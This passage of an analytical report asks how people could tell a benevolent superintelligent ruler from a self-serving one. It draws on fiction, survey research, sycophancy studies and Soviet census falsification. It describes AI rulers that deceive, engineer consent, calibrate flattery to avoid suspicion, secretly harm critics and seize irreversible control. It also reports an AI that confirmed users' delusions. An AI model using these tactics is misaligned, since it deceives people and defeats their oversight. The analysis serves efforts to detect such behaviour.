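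One study of AI conversations found that severe potential for distorted beliefs, the most common severe problem, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Some users sent messages that the AI had drafted for them and later regretted it, with words like "it wasn't me". Asking users at the time might not have revealed these problems. In separate feedback data, users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion.

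These users could regret their messages partly because the AI didn't control what happened next, so they could see how the other person reacted or talk to a friend. A ruler that shaped people's later experiences could prevent such regret and then cite its absence as proof that they approved.

The replies to Reay's post show how this could be used to justify deception. One commenter suggests that Albert could predict how the programmers would feel after seeing the consequences, and act against their present wishes if they would regret refusing more than agreeing. Another asks how Albert could know this, and says that a well-designed AI wouldn't trust its model of people in circumstances where nobody had checked it. A ruler could also make its own prediction come true, by deceiving people and then arranging what they learned afterwards so that they thanked it.

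Giving people more information and time wouldn't solve this if the ruler selected the information. The woman could study her tumour for a month and still be reading a longer version of one of the three answers.

The definition of a steward has the same problem, because it depends on standards that people would endorse if well informed. If the ruler can produce that endorsement, people can't use it to tell which kind of ruler they have. They could compare their current views with what they said before the handover would count as being misled. A large difference would be a reason to investigate, but it might mean that they had learned something.

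### Manipulation as evidence of aims

If the argument from foresight is right, stewards and keepers both manipulate everyone they speak to, so finding manipulation has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't help tell them apart. Some looser definitions lead to nearly the same result. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that we could attribute intent to an AI based on its foreseeable effects, much as the law does with negligence. This makes sense for a chatbot, but a superintelligence foresees so many of its effects that it would count as intending almost everything it caused.

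If only some influence is manipulation, finding manipulation can be evidence of a keeper, but the strength of that evidence depends on how often a steward would also manipulate. Most philosophers think manipulation is sometimes justified, for example to stop someone from going back to an abusive partner she has decided to leave. Suppose people can check independently whether a statement would lose its effect after disclosure, and that 20% of a steward's important statements would, compared with 40% of a keeper's. Finding one such statement would lower the probability that the ruler is a steward from 50% to 33%. If the ruler wrote the disclosures itself, the test would be useless, because nearly every statement would pass under either kind of ruler.

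The subject of the manipulation may matter more. A steward that tricks people into quitting smoking has no obvious need to mislead them about its own aims. Suppose a check of the ruler's statements about itself would have a 5% chance of finding manipulation if the ruler is a steward and a 60% chance if it is a keeper. If people started out thinking the two equally likely, finding manipulation would lower the chance they give to a steward from 50% to about 8%. The 5% may be too low, since a benevolent ruler might hide for people's own good, as Tegmark's protector god does. Still, if people could make only a few independent checks, they should use them on what the ruler says about itself and about anyone who might contradict it.

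## Fiction about people unsure of their AI rulers

Science fiction writers have described people unsure of their AI rulers since at least the 1940s. Their stories can serve as thought experiments because the author can tell the reader whether a character drew the right conclusion from the evidence. Nobody could confirm the conclusions of people living under a real superintelligence in this way.

### Investigating a hidden policy

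In Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), four supercomputers called the Machines manage the world economy in 2052. They ought to be reliable, but small inefficiencies have begun to appear. Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, questions the officials who run Earth's four regions. He finds that the errors have hurt people and companies linked to the Society for Humanity, a movement that opposes the Machines.

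This pattern is very unlikely to be an accident. Suppose that 2% of managers belong to the Society and that four independent errors each harm one manager. The probability that all four are members is 0.02⁴, or about one in six million.

But the pattern fits more than one explanation. Byerley thinks that Society members have been disobeying the Machines in order to discredit them, and he wants to suppress the Society. Susan Calvin, an expert on robots, replies that the Machines would notice any disobedience and allow for it in their next calculation, so they must have intended the errors. On her account, the Machines believe that humanity needs them, have done small harms to their opponents to protect their position, and keep this secret so that people won't resist.

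Calvin deduces that the Machines secretly weaken their opponents, but a keeper might do the same. Everything Byerley found would be about as likely under a keeper as under a steward. Calvin bases her belief that the Machines mean well on how people built them. Asimov's robots must obey a First Law, which forbids them to harm a human being or to let one come to harm through inaction, and she concludes that the Machines have extended it to humanity as a whole. Someone who doubted that the law still governed the Machines would have no reason to share her confidence.

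Byerley accepts Calvin's explanation but is horrified that humanity has lost its say in its own future. She answers that it never had one, because natural and economic forces always limited what people could choose.

The ruler in D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966) uses force openly, so nobody needs to investigate it. A North American government gives a computer called Colossus irreversible control of its nuclear weapons. Colossus finds a Soviet counterpart, and when the two governments cut the link between the computers, each computer fires a missile at the other's country. The computers refuse to stop the missiles until the governments restore the link. Later Colossus fires another missile at Los Angeles as punishment for sabotage.

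Because the coercion is obvious, people try to resist. Charles Forbin, who designed Colossus and now lives under its cameras, pretends to have a love affair with a colleague so they can talk in private. People who believed their ruler was kind would have less reason to set up a private channel, and might not have one when they needed it.

Colossus is open about its methods, but its aims are harder to judge. It discusses plans for improving humanity, and it enforces its rules openly, as Tegmark's benevolent dictator does. Still, a ruler that attacks a city to punish a few saboteurs is much more likely to be a keeper than a steward.

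Colossus tells Forbin that he and the rest of humanity will come to respect and even love it. Forbin answers "Never!", but the novel's last word is "Never?" In the sequel, *The Fall of Colossus* (1974), a sect worships the computer. Their devotion is weak evidence about its aims, since Colossus expected to win people over after threatening them with nuclear weapons.

### Witnesses the ruler has changed

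Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947) goes further, because its rulers can make people content by operating on their brains. Small black robots called humanoids arrive in a town and offer their services for free. They follow a Prime Directive "to serve and obey and guard men from harm". They replace the police and the bank tellers, and they ruin Underhill, who sells simpler robots. Soon they forbid anything that might be dangerous, and they take away and operate on anyone who resists.

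Underhill's lodger, an old man named Sledge, turns out to have invented the humanoids. One of his discoveries had led to a war that destroyed his planet, so he built machines to protect people and made sure that no human could misuse them. He now regrets building them. He and Underhill try to destroy the humanoids' centre on another planet with a beam but fail, and the humanoids operate on Sledge. He comes back with no memory of his earlier life and says he is happy.

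Underhill has unusually good evidence, because he knew Sledge before the operation. A stranger who met Sledge afterwards would hear only a contented old man. If the humanoids operated on everyone who complained, contentment measured by a survey might even rise as more people objected. Underhill also knows what happens to people who resist, so his word would be unreliable if he later told a neighbour he was happy.

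The reader learns that the humanoids do follow their Prime Directive. They are honest about their aim and sincerely protect people, but they count only safety and happiness as good. In this report's terms, they are a distorting keeper. People who looked for lies about the ruler's purpose could miss a keeper like this, because its stated purpose is true.

Williamson later traced the story's feeling to his early childhood on a remote ranch in Mexico, where his mother was so afraid of the surroundings that she kept him in a crib. He remembered the crib as a psychological prison, and he felt overprotected by people he could not hate because he loved them. People can confine those they care about, as his mother did, so tight restrictions alone are not strong evidence that a ruler doesn't care.

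"Friendship Is Optimal" (2012), by the pseudonymous writer Iceman, is fan fiction based on the children's franchise My Little Pony, about a ruler that needs people's consent. Hanna, who runs a games studio, builds an AI called Celest-A.I. to manage an online game set in the ponies' world. She gives it a single drive, to satisfy everybody's values "through friendship and ponies". Celest-A.I. then invents a way to move people's minds into the game permanently, which destroys their bodies, but it may do this only to people who agree.

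Celest-A.I. can interpret this rule loosely, according to TV Tropes, a wiki where fans catalogue storytelling devices. A person has to say the right words but need not understand them or be sober. Hanna's colleague Lars gets drunk on one virtual beer, and the story suggests that Celest-A.I. injected alcohol into his blood to make him easier to persuade. When he objects that arranging events to make people agree is coercion, it answers that this isn't coercion as its program defines the word. It seldom lies outright. It is allowed to tell the studio's employees only what it believes, and it manages them by choosing which true things to say.

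Lars agrees and spends an unhappy first month as a pony. He then learns that Celest-A.I. could have altered his mind so that he enjoyed it, but only if he wanted the change, and at first he would have refused. He asks why it didn't make him want it. Celest-A.I. stares at him, and he realises that it has. He asks for the change and gets it. Anyone who checked the record would find a genuine request from a person who was happy with the result.

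Almost everyone on Earth eventually agrees to move into the game. The last human refuses until he dies, so Celest-A.I.'s persuasion has some limit. TV Tropes points out that Celest-A.I. will ask again after every refusal, but can treat a single yes as consent even if the person said it in anger. Someone with a one-in-a-thousand chance of giving in each day, independent of other days, would have a 97% chance of giving in within ten years. Near-universal consent obtained this way is better evidence of the ruler's persistence than of what people want.

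### What only the reader knows

Readers of "Friendship Is Optimal" know things the people in the game probably never will. After the last human dies, Celest-A.I. turns the Earth into computing hardware, then does the same to other worlds, killing intelligent species that don't meet its definition of human. TV Tropes raises the possibility that it gives its residents a comforting illusion. Hanna badly wants not to have made a terrible mistake, and Celest-A.I. could satisfy that wish by controlling what she finds out.

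Even knowing all this, readers split fairly evenly between calling the story's world a utopia and calling it a horrifying dystopia, according to *MLP*, an essay on the franchise and its fans. A typical reaction was that the story's world would be hell but still better than the present one. TV Tropes says that some readers needed someone to explain that the story was meant to be cosmic horror.

These are impressions of a fan community, not survey results. But the readers had the same facts, so much of their disagreement was presumably about which facts mattered. This suggests that two people could know everything about a ruler and still disagree about whether it was a steward, because they might judge it by different standards.

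In Iain M. Banks's Culture novels (1987 to 2012), the characters themselves have this disagreement. The Culture is a civilisation of many worlds where nobody needs money and hugely intelligent AIs called Minds organise life for everyone's well-being. In *Consider Phlebas* (1987), Horza fights for the Culture's enemies because he thinks machines have taken over its people's lives. Better evidence that the citizens are comfortable wouldn't change his mind, because he doesn't claim that they live badly.

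*The Player of Games* (1988) gives critics like Horza some support. Special Circumstances, the Culture's covert service, wants the champion player Gurgeh to go on a long mission to a cruel empire. A drone that the service has apparently expelled persuades him to cheat at a game, then blackmails him into going. Gurgeh learns that the service used him, but only the reader learns, at the end, that the helpful drone on his journey was the blackmailer in disguise. The mission helps bring down the empire, so the book shows benevolent rulers manipulating someone for a good cause. Gurgeh would have been wrong to infer from the blackmail alone that his rulers were keepers.

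In *Look to Windward* (2000), the Culture interferes in the politics of another species and sets off a civil war that kills billions. It admits responsibility, and some survivors seek revenge. The admission is some evidence of good faith, because a ruler that cared only about its reputation would have preferred to hide its part. But benevolent rulers still caused a catastrophe, so even terrible results don't prove bad aims.

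In Neal Shusterman's *Thunderhead* (2018), an AI called the Thunderhead governs a united Earth where people have almost eliminated disease and natural death. Humans called scythes kill people to limit the population, and the Thunderhead may not interfere with them. Between chapters, it reflects in the first person on its duties and its care for humanity. Readers therefore know that it means well, while the characters have to judge from what it does.

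Near the end, a scythe sinks the island from which the scythes govern themselves. The Thunderhead makes every loudspeaker on Earth wail, then classifies everyone except one young man as "unsavory", a status for troublemakers to whom it won't speak. A religious group believes the wail fulfils a prophecy. Other people, having suddenly lost the adviser they relied on, could reasonably suspect that it had malfunctioned or turned against them. The reader knows that the Thunderhead is responding to the disaster.

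Readers can trust the Thunderhead's reflections because, by convention, a novelist who shows a character's private thoughts usually means them to be true. If the Thunderhead had published the same reflections, its citizens would have had only another statement by a ruler about itself. To get anything similar to what readers have, people under a real ruler would have to inspect its internal workings.

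### How plots distort the evidence

A story can suggest something to check. A reader of "The Evitable Conflict" might look at whether the ruler's critics lose their jobs unusually often, and a reader of "Friendship Is Optimal" might ask how many times people had refused before they agreed. But a story can't show how likely its events are, because its author decides what happens. Asimov could have added a page giving the Machines some other purpose without contradicting any clue Byerley found. When Williamson rewrote his story as a novel, his editor, John W. Campbell, got him to write a new ending involving psychic powers.

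Fiction writers also depend on the theories of their time. *Friendship is Optimal is Science Fiction* (2023) objects that nothing anyone had built resembled Celest-A.I., which starts with a formal goal and works out for itself that it should become more intelligent and powerful. It adds that no system then in existence was an agent in the relevant sense. This second point has weakened as companies have released AIs that carry out long tasks on their own. But developers still train these AIs on large numbers of examples instead of writing them a one-line goal, so the story is a better guide to how an AI ruler might exploit a rule about consent than to how anyone would build such a ruler.

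Mystery plots need clues, too. The Machines harm only their opponents, which leaves a pattern for Byerley to find. A keeper able to plan the world's economy could presumably have hidden this pattern by harming a few of its supporters as well. Suppose that 100 worlds have keepers and that people find a revealing clue in only five. In the other 95, people never suspect anything, so the characters would have no mystery to solve. A writer who wants a story about discovery will choose one of the five, and someone who knew such rulers only from fiction would expect to find a clue every time.

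A good ruler whose people have no complaints is also hard to write about. Banks's main characters mostly work for the Culture's diplomats or spies and deal with less happy civilisations. Shusterman wanted to describe a perfect world, and most of the danger in it comes from the human scythes. There is therefore little fiction about a steward that governs quietly or a keeper that makes no mistakes, though people would find these two rulers the hardest to tell apart.

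## What contentment and free choice show when the ruler can shape both

Political scientists have surveyed people living under authoritarian governments, and most say they support the government. Some have good reasons, since a harsh government can still raise living standards. Others may be afraid to complain, may have adjusted to having few options, or may have been misled by the government. Contentment under a superintelligence could have any of these causes, and each would require a different check.

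| Why someone says she is content | What she would say anonymously | What might change her answer |
|---|---|---|
| Her life is good | That she is content | A worse life |
| She is afraid to complain | That she is discontented | Safety |
| She has adjusted to few options | That she is content | More options |
| The ruler has misled her | That she is content | Accurate information |

### Fear of complaining

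*Preference falsification* is stating in public a view one does not hold, for fear of the consequences of stating one's real view. The economist Timur Kuran uses the idea to explain why revolutions surprise almost everyone. In an interview with Persuasion, he recalls that weeks before the Russian revolution of February 1917, Lenin told an audience that he would not live to see the great revolution.

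Kuran (1989) argues in *Sparks and prairie fires* that people who dislike their government hide it while the opposition looks weak, so a slight rise in the opposition's apparent size can make support collapse. Suppose ten people all dislike their government. One will protest whatever the others do. Two will join if they see two protesters, and the other seven need to see three, four, and so on up to nine, respectively. Only one person protests. But if one of the two who were waiting for two protesters becomes willing to join after seeing one, everyone else follows and all ten protest. A survey the day before would have found only one opponent, even though all ten disliked the government.

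Researchers try to measure hidden opposition with a *list experiment*. They randomly divide people into two groups, then show one group a list of harmless items and the other the same list plus a sensitive item. Everyone reports only how many items they agree with, so nobody has to reveal their opinion of any single item. Because the groups are random, the difference between their average counts estimates the share of people who agree with the sensitive item.

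*Is Putin's popularity (still) real?* (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2023) reports that in January 2015, Russians who saw a list of three politicians supported 1.11 of them on average, while those who saw the same list plus Vladimir Putin supported 1.92. The difference of 0.81 suggests that 81% supported Putin. When interviewers asked directly, 86% said they did. The five-point gap could easily be chance, so most of Putin's support looked sincere.

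When the researchers repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021, the list estimates were 9 to 23 points below the direct ones. This gap may reflect growing fear, but they had also tested placebo lists that added someone Russians presumably felt free to criticise, such as Fidel Castro or the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev.

| Person and date | Support when asked directly | Support by list | Gap in points |
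|---|---|---|---|
| Putin, January 2015 | 86% | 81% | 5 |
| Castro, 2015 | 60% | 51% | 9 |
| Castro, March 2021 | 56% | 34% | 22 |
| Putin, June 2021 | 69% | 46–48% | 21–23 |
| Brezhnev, June 2021 | 61% | 39% | 22 |
| Putin, June 2022 | 84% | 63% | 21 |
| Castro, June 2022 | 54% | 40% | 14 |

If Russians had no reason to lie about Castro and Brezhnev, the list method itself must lower the estimates. Frye and colleagues call this *artificial deflation*: people undercount items, and they undercount more as the list gets longer. It could account for most or all of the gap for Putin. If fear caused the gap instead, Russians must have exaggerated their support for Castro and Brezhnev about as much as their support for Putin. Fear would also have to explain why lists and direct questions gave similar results for Alexei Navalny, an opposition leader the government had just arrested.

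Frye and colleagues think Putin was probably about as popular as the polls suggested, though they can't rule out some lying. They also accept that the undercount might differ from one politician to the next, in which case these lists couldn't measure anyone's popularity. Subtracting Castro's gap from Putin's in June 2022 leaves seven points that might be due to fear. But each list estimate has a margin of error of about nine points, so those seven points might be due to chance.

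### The dispute over China

The gaps in China are larger. For *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] in Surveys?*, Carter, Carter and Schick (2024) ran two online surveys in June and November 2020, each with about 2,000 people. When asked directly, about 95% of respondents said they supported Xi Jinping's leadership, but the list estimates were between 65% and 70%. Between 85% and 89% said directly that China's system of government was better than any other they could think of, but the list estimate was just over 50%.

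Carter and colleagues treat the list figures as an upper limit on real support, because people who fear online surveillance may not trust even a list. Frye's placebo results suggest correcting the figures upward instead. If Chinese respondents undercounted by 20 points, as Russians sometimes did, this would explain most of the average gap of 28.5 points.

Simple undercounting doesn't explain one result. When the researchers asked directly, only 8% of the respondents who said they wouldn't join a protest gave fear as their reason. In the list experiment, nearly 40% of all respondents agreed that fear kept them from protesting, and undercounting would have lowered this figure. Careless answers could have raised it, since random errors can pull an estimate towards 50%, but Carter and colleagues found much the same results after removing inattentive respondents. At least some of the fear therefore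 seems to be real.

Other researchers have found smaller gaps. Nicholson and Huang (2022), in *Making the List*, surveyed 1,602 Chinese internet users in 2018. When asked directly, 90.4% said they trusted the central government, while a list experiment put the figure at 76.7%. Earlier list experiments in China had produced gaps of 4, 25 and 28 points. *In Search of Self-Censorship* (2020) cites experiments in which Chinese respondents did not give more politically correct answers after learning that a survey had links to the party.

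Fear may not be the only reason people overstate their support. China Leadership Monitor notes a concern that some Chinese citizens treat a survey as a test with right answers. Nicholson and Huang found that people who habitually adjust their behaviour to impress others overstated their trust in the central government more than other people. People with high incomes also overstated it, but those with low incomes did not, perhaps because the better off had more to lose. A ruler that made everybody rich might therefore hear more insincere praise, even if it never threatened anyone.

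### Why anonymity would not be enough

A list experiment protects people only if nobody can work out their views on the harmless items. Suppose a superintelligence knows a woman well enough to predict that she agrees with two of the three harmless items. If she sees the list that also includes the sensitive item and answers "two", it knows she didn't agree with that item. People who realised this would have no more reason to be honest than if the ruler had asked them directly.

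Even if people could safely measure fear, they might find fear under a steward too. Sparrow expects people to pander to a friendly superintelligence because only its goodwill would protect them, much as dogs and cats work to please the humans who feed them. Widespread fear would be better evidence of a keeper if the ruler could easily have reduced it and didn't try.

Anonymity also can't expose a belief that the ruler has produced, because the person sincerely holds it. Buckley, Marquardt and colleagues (2023) show in *Endogenous Popularity* how such beliefs can be produced on a small scale. In four Russian surveys between November 2020 and September 2021, they told some respondents that Putin's approval rating was lower than in recent years and others that a strong and stable majority supported him. Both statements were true and described nearly the same figure. The discouraging version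 reduced support for Putin by 6 to 11 points, while the encouraging one had no clear effect, perhaps because most people already believed it.

In the largest survey, Buckley and colleagues followed these statements with a list experiment. After the discouraging version, support fell by a similar amount in the direct answers and the list estimate. If that version had only made people feel safer about admitting their opposition, only the direct answers would have changed. The researchers conclude that some people had changed their minds.

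A single true sentence from a stranger had this effect, and a superintelligent ruler might choose nearly everything people heard about it. Imagine 1,000 people living under such a ruler, of whom 600 are content for good reasons, 200 are content because the ruler has misled them, 100 hide their discontent, and 100 admit it. In a direct survey, 90% say they are content. A perfect list experiment corrects this to 80%, but it can't separate the people who were misled from those who are content for good reasons, because both groups are telling the truth about how they feel.

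### Adjustment to few options

In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the story in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to describe an *adaptive preference*, a sincere preference that someone forms by adjusting to a restricted situation. He distinguished this from deliberately training yourself to want what you can have. The fox doesn't notice that his wants have changed, so testing his honesty wouldn't reveal the change.

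The economist Amartya Sen's *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985) cites a survey conducted near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. In it, 48.5% of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with only 2.5% of widows, even though widows were an especially deprived group. Sen argued that people who have been poor for a long time may learn to expect little, so their satisfaction is a bad measure of how well they are doing. He proposed looking instead at their *capabilities*, meaning what they are able to do and be. Medical examinations could have revealed more about the widows' health than asking them how they felt.

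In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum, a philosopher who developed Sen's approach, described women in a dry region of Andhra Pradesh. They were badly malnourished and had no reliable clean water, but had apparently felt no anger about it. After a government programme brought them together to discuss their situation, they began to demand better conditions. Nussbaum drew up a list of capabilities that every society should secure, including bodily health, political participation and play. People could use such a list to judge a ruler without relying on how satisfied its subjects are.

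Critics worry that outsiders with a list will override people's real choices. The philosopher Uma Narayan discussed women in a secluded Muslim community in Old Delhi who wore the veil. They disliked some of the restrictions, valued some of what they gained by accepting them, and knew that they were compromising. An outsider who dismissed their choice as an adaptation would ignore their own judgement of their situation. Nussbaum answers in part that her list covers what people can do and leaves them free not to do it. Sen similarly distinguishes fasting from starving, because someone who fasts could choose to eat.

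This answer would help people ruled by a superintelligence. If hardly anyone wrote books or held public office, people could ask whether those who tried were able to. They could also give a randomly chosen group more options and see whether they remained content with what they had before. But a change of mind would be hard to interpret. Someone could say that the women in Andhra Pradesh had discovered what they wanted, or that the organisers had taught them to want it. The same doubt would apply to any group the ruler helped to teach.

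People would probably adapt under a steward as well. If a benevolent ruler banned a dangerous sport, people might stop missing it after a generation. Adaptive preferences are therefore evidence that options are narrow, but people would still need to ask whom the restrictions served. A ban on mountain climbing would fit a steward if it prevented many deaths, but it would fit a keeper better if it mostly kept people away from the ruler's mines.

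### Approval when beliefs are false

AI systems already help form people's beliefs, and their users often rate the result. Of the 1.5 million Claude conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, only 0.076% had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, usually because the AI agreed too readily with something the user already suspected rather than inventing falsehoods of its own. For example, some users thought that relatives or intelligence agencies were watching them, and the AI answered with words like "CONFIRMED".

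The researchers also found signs that the harm had actually happened. In 0.048% of conversations, a user appeared to have adopted a false belief, and in 0.018%, a user appeared to have acted against their own values. These are probably underestimates, because someone who later regrets following an AI's advice may never tell the AI.

The approval ratings came from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate. Approval was above average for conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, and for those in which users had actually adopted false beliefs. But users gave far fewer thumbs-up than average to conversations in which they had acted or made judgements against their own values.

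The difference probably depends on whether people noticed the harm. Sharma and colleagues often identified actions against a user's values from the user's expressions of regret, so those users' low ratings are unsurprising. Most users with false beliefs kept believing them, and someone who thinks an AI has helped them uncover a conspiracy has good reason to be grateful.

These ratings show that high approval can coexist with false beliefs, but they can't show that distortion caused the approval or that users would choose a distorted answer over an accurate one. Users rated whole conversations, so a thumbs-up might have been for a useful letter the AI drafted in the same conversation. Nobody knows how the same user would have rated a reply that challenged the false belief. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't.

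The classifications are uncertain too, because another Claude model made them. Its judgement was within one level of a human's in over 95% of the cases the researchers checked. But the scale had only four levels, from none to severe, so a one-level difference could be important.

### Experiments with flattering AI

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by randomly assigning people to different kinds of AI. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants in two experiments rated a flattering AI's answers 9% higher in quality than those of a less flattering one, and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. They also had more trust in it, including in its morality and integrity. They had treated its agreement with them as evidence of its character, and people would be tempted to do the same with a pleasant ruler.

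People object to flattery when they notice it. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants rated AI replies to personal and work conflicts. The replies ranged from critical to extremely flattering. Ratings were higher for neutral or affirming replies than for critical ones, but fell as the flattery became excessive. The most flattering replies made the AI seem biased and too eager to please.

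People also object to an AI that is too detached. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants gave an AI with a deliberately objective manner an average trust score of 3.73, compared with 4.26 for the ordinary version, and were less satisfied with it. The ordinary version scored highest on both measures, ahead of two versions the researchers had made more flattering.

Together these results suggest that people like an AI best when it agrees with them somewhat, but not so often that they become suspicious. A superintelligence could learn how much agreement would make each person suspicious and stay just below that level. Its approval ratings would then reflect how well it had judged that level, and would be high whether or not it cared about people. A steward might get lower ratings than a keeper if it told people more things they didn't want to hear.

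Flattery could also weaken people's contact with each other. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports this effect in experiments that compared AI that affirmed users' views with AI that stayed impartial. Friends who disagree are one of the few sources of information that a ruler might not control, so people who found them tiring would lose a way to check what the ruler told them.

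### Elections and tolerated critics

The freedom to vote, criticise and leave is imperfect evidence that a ruler is benevolent, because authoritarian rulers often allow some of these things too. The economist Sergei Guriev and the political scientist Daniel Treisman call many modern dictators *informational autocrats*, because they keep power mainly by convincing the public that they govern well. In their account, such a ruler avoids visible mass violence because it would undermine that impression. He buys off or censors the well-informed minority, and holds elections that he expects to win.

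A ruler can win approval this way even while governing badly. In Xiang and Neo's *Political fact checking and its effects on public attitudes*, a survey experiment with 2,236 people in China, misinformation that put a favourable spin on the economy and air pollution improved people's views of the government. Buckley's results suggest that popularity also helps a ruler stay popular, since some people support a leader partly because others do.

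The autocrats Guriev and Treisman describe are vulnerable to economic crises because people can tell they have become poorer, whatever the news reports. A superintelligence might seldom face this problem, since it could make people prosperous while misleading them about its aims. A keeper might therefore hold elections and permit critics with little risk, so people should ask whether criticism ever changes the ruler's major plans. If critics often get a park reopened but have never altered plans for land or energy, their freedom to speak is weak evidence that the ruler is a steward.

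### The bystander who never has to act

Even a vote that the ruler leaves alone may not be free. In 1969, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt imagined a man called Black who wants another man, Jones, to make a particular decision. Black can control Jones's mind but will intervene only if Jones is about to choose differently. Jones, for his own reasons, makes the decision Black wants, so Black does nothing. Frankfurt argued that Jones is morally responsible for his choice even though he couldn't have chosen otherwise.

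Frankfurt was writing about responsibility, but his example also shows a problem with evidence. An investigator who examined Jones's decision would find no interference, because there was none. Likewise, a superintelligence that would intervene only if a vote were about to go against it could have no record of interference, because every vote so far had gone its way.

Suppose that in each referendum, voters have a 98% chance of choosing what the ruler wants, independently of the other results. The chance that the ruler never needs to interfere in twenty referendums is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. If the ruler has shaped people's wishes so that they agree with it 99.9% of the time, the chance rises to 98%. An honest count of every vote would then probably reveal no interference, even though the ruler would never have accepted a defeat.

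Critics of Frankfurt's example point out that Black needs an early sign of what Jones will decide, and no such sign can be completely reliable if Jones's choice is really open until he makes it. A superintelligence would face a version of this problem in practice. Even if it predicted most votes correctly, it might get one wrong, and would then have to accept the result or interfere late, when people were more likely to notice. Close votes with surprising results would therefore deserve the most careful investigation.

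### Leaving

Leaving can be more informative than voting, because people have to give something up to leave and it doesn't depend on an official count. More than two and a half million people left East Germany between its founding in 1949 and 1961, when its government built the Berlin Wall to stop them. But they had somewhere to go, and a superintelligence might rule the whole world. If it offered people an island to govern themselves, hardly anyone might move there. People might stay because they were happy where they were, because they were afraid to go, or because they believed what the ruler had told them about life on the island.

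Movement in the other direction would be more useful evidence. If people grew up on the island with their own schools and newspapers, then visited the ruler's territory and chose to stay, the ruler couldn't have shaped the values they arrived with. It could still have influenced them during the visit. Islanders would learn more if visitors regularly came home and described what they had seen, and if people who had moved could return.

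### Whether a kind ruler leaves people free

Sparrow would say that none of this makes people free while the ruler can overrule them. Even if a friendly AI asks people what they want and then does it, they must also be able to stop it when its reasons fail to convince them. He follows Pettit in requiring that people can effectively contest the ruler's decisions. In ordinary politics, the final check on a government is that its citizens can overthrow it.

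Sparrow argues that people would remain under a superintelligence's power even if it were guaranteed never to want to harm them, because it would still be able to harm them if it did want to. An AI designed to be incapable of wanting to harm them might leave them free, but he doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence. Such an AI would also be dangerous if its designers had built in a mistaken idea of people's interests.

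Pettit's *eyeball test* for domination is whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or deference. Sparrow thinks people would fail it with any superintelligence, since they could never be its equals. The test relies on people usually having an accurate sense of where they stand. A keeper could get people to pass by convincing them they were its partners, while a steward might make them fail by telling them the truth about its power.

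On Sparrow's view, people would be unfree under either ruler, but the two rulers could still respond differently to opposition. A vote that the ruler had a real chance of losing could therefore be evidence of its aims.

### What a real test of freedom would require

Such a vote would need to meet at least four conditions:

- The ruler strongly prefers one outcome, and people know this from something other than its own word.
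- Voters have had years to form their views using people and records that it doesn't control.
- People can cast their votes secretly and count them without its machines.
- The result takes effect even if the ruler loses, and it can't quietly reverse the decision later.

Secret ballots deal with fear, and independent sources make planted beliefs less likely. It is harder to correct for voters having adjusted to few options, because those who have never lived without the ruler may not be able to imagine doing so. To help with this, people could choose a hundred towns at random and let them run their own schools, news and public services for a generation, then ask both those towns and the rest of the world whether they wanted the ruler to stay. If 90% of people elsewhere wanted it to stay and only 40% of people in these towns did, the ruler's influence or people's dependence on it would be likely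 explanations. If the figures were close, people could be more confident that the ruler had not simply produced its own support.

The experiment would work only if the ruler stayed out of the towns and people could check that it had. The ruler would also have to treat the towns fairly. A keeper could withhold medicine until independence looked like a mistake, or send so much help that residents became grateful.

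The most informative vote would be on whether to remove the ruler. After a complete handover of power, people could hold that vote only with the ruler's permission, and the ruler would decide whether to obey the result. People could enforce the result only if the handover had not happened, or if the ruler had reversed it by giving up power it could have kept.

People could still learn something from a smaller defeat for the ruler. Suppose they reject a project the ruler badly wants, and that a steward would accept this 90% of the time and a keeper 45%. If they initially think there is a 50% chance that the ruler is a steward, they should raise that to 67% when it accepts the result. The keeper's figure is a guess, and it would be higher for a patient keeper that could wait for voters to change their minds. A hundred votes that produced the result the ruler wanted would be much weaker evidence,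 because neither kind of ruler would have had to give anything up.

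## Falsified statistics under authoritarian regimes and how outsiders found them

Unlike survey answers and votes, figures on births, deaths and incomes don't depend on how people feel about their ruler. But somebody has to collect and publish them, and governments have often falsified figures that made them look bad. Outsiders have caught some of these governments, occasionally within months but in one case only after half a century.

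A keeper that treated people well for its own purposes would not need to falsify welfare figures, so checking those figures could expose only a ruler that neglected or harmed people.

### The Soviet census of 1937

In January 1934, Stalin told a Communist Party congress that the Soviet population had reached 168 million. The demographer Mark Tolts (2001), in *The Failure of Demographic Statistics*, compares this with the government's own estimate of about 160.5 million, which showed that the population had fallen in 1933, a year of famine. Mikhail Kurman, who worked in the statistical office, recalled that Stalin had added about 8 million himself. When the head of the office later raised the matter, Stalin replied that he himself knew which figure to give. In 1935, Stalin claimed that the population was growing by about 3 million a year.

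Three years of the growth Stalin claimed would have brought the population to 177 million by January 1937, when the government held its first census in ten years. Official projections were even higher, at 186.4 million, according to von Geldern's *The Lost Census*. The census counted 162 million people, fewer than Stalin had claimed three years earlier.

The government suppressed the result and announced that the organisers had violated the principles of statistical science. Between 1937 and 1939 it executed three successive heads of the statistical office. Their replacements ran a new census in January 1939.

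| Date | Figure given to the public | Figure inside the government |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 1934 | 168 million | 160.5 million |
| January 1937 | none | 162.0 million |
| January 1939 | 170.6 million | 167.3 million (preliminary) |

Statmuseum's *Censuses on the brink of the War* recounts that Stalin received the preliminary 1939 census figure on 10 February and told a party congress on 10 March that the population was 170 million. Officials reached the published total by adding people from "control forms", which were meant to catch anyone the census takers had missed, and then raising the result by a further 1%.

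Foreigners were suspicious from the start. In 1939, Time reported that the suppressed census and the disappearance of its statisticians had led people abroad to think the population had fallen. It also said observers wondered how the new figures could show any increase in Ukraine after millions had died there. They had no better count, but they knew about the famine, and these figures were hard to reconcile with it.

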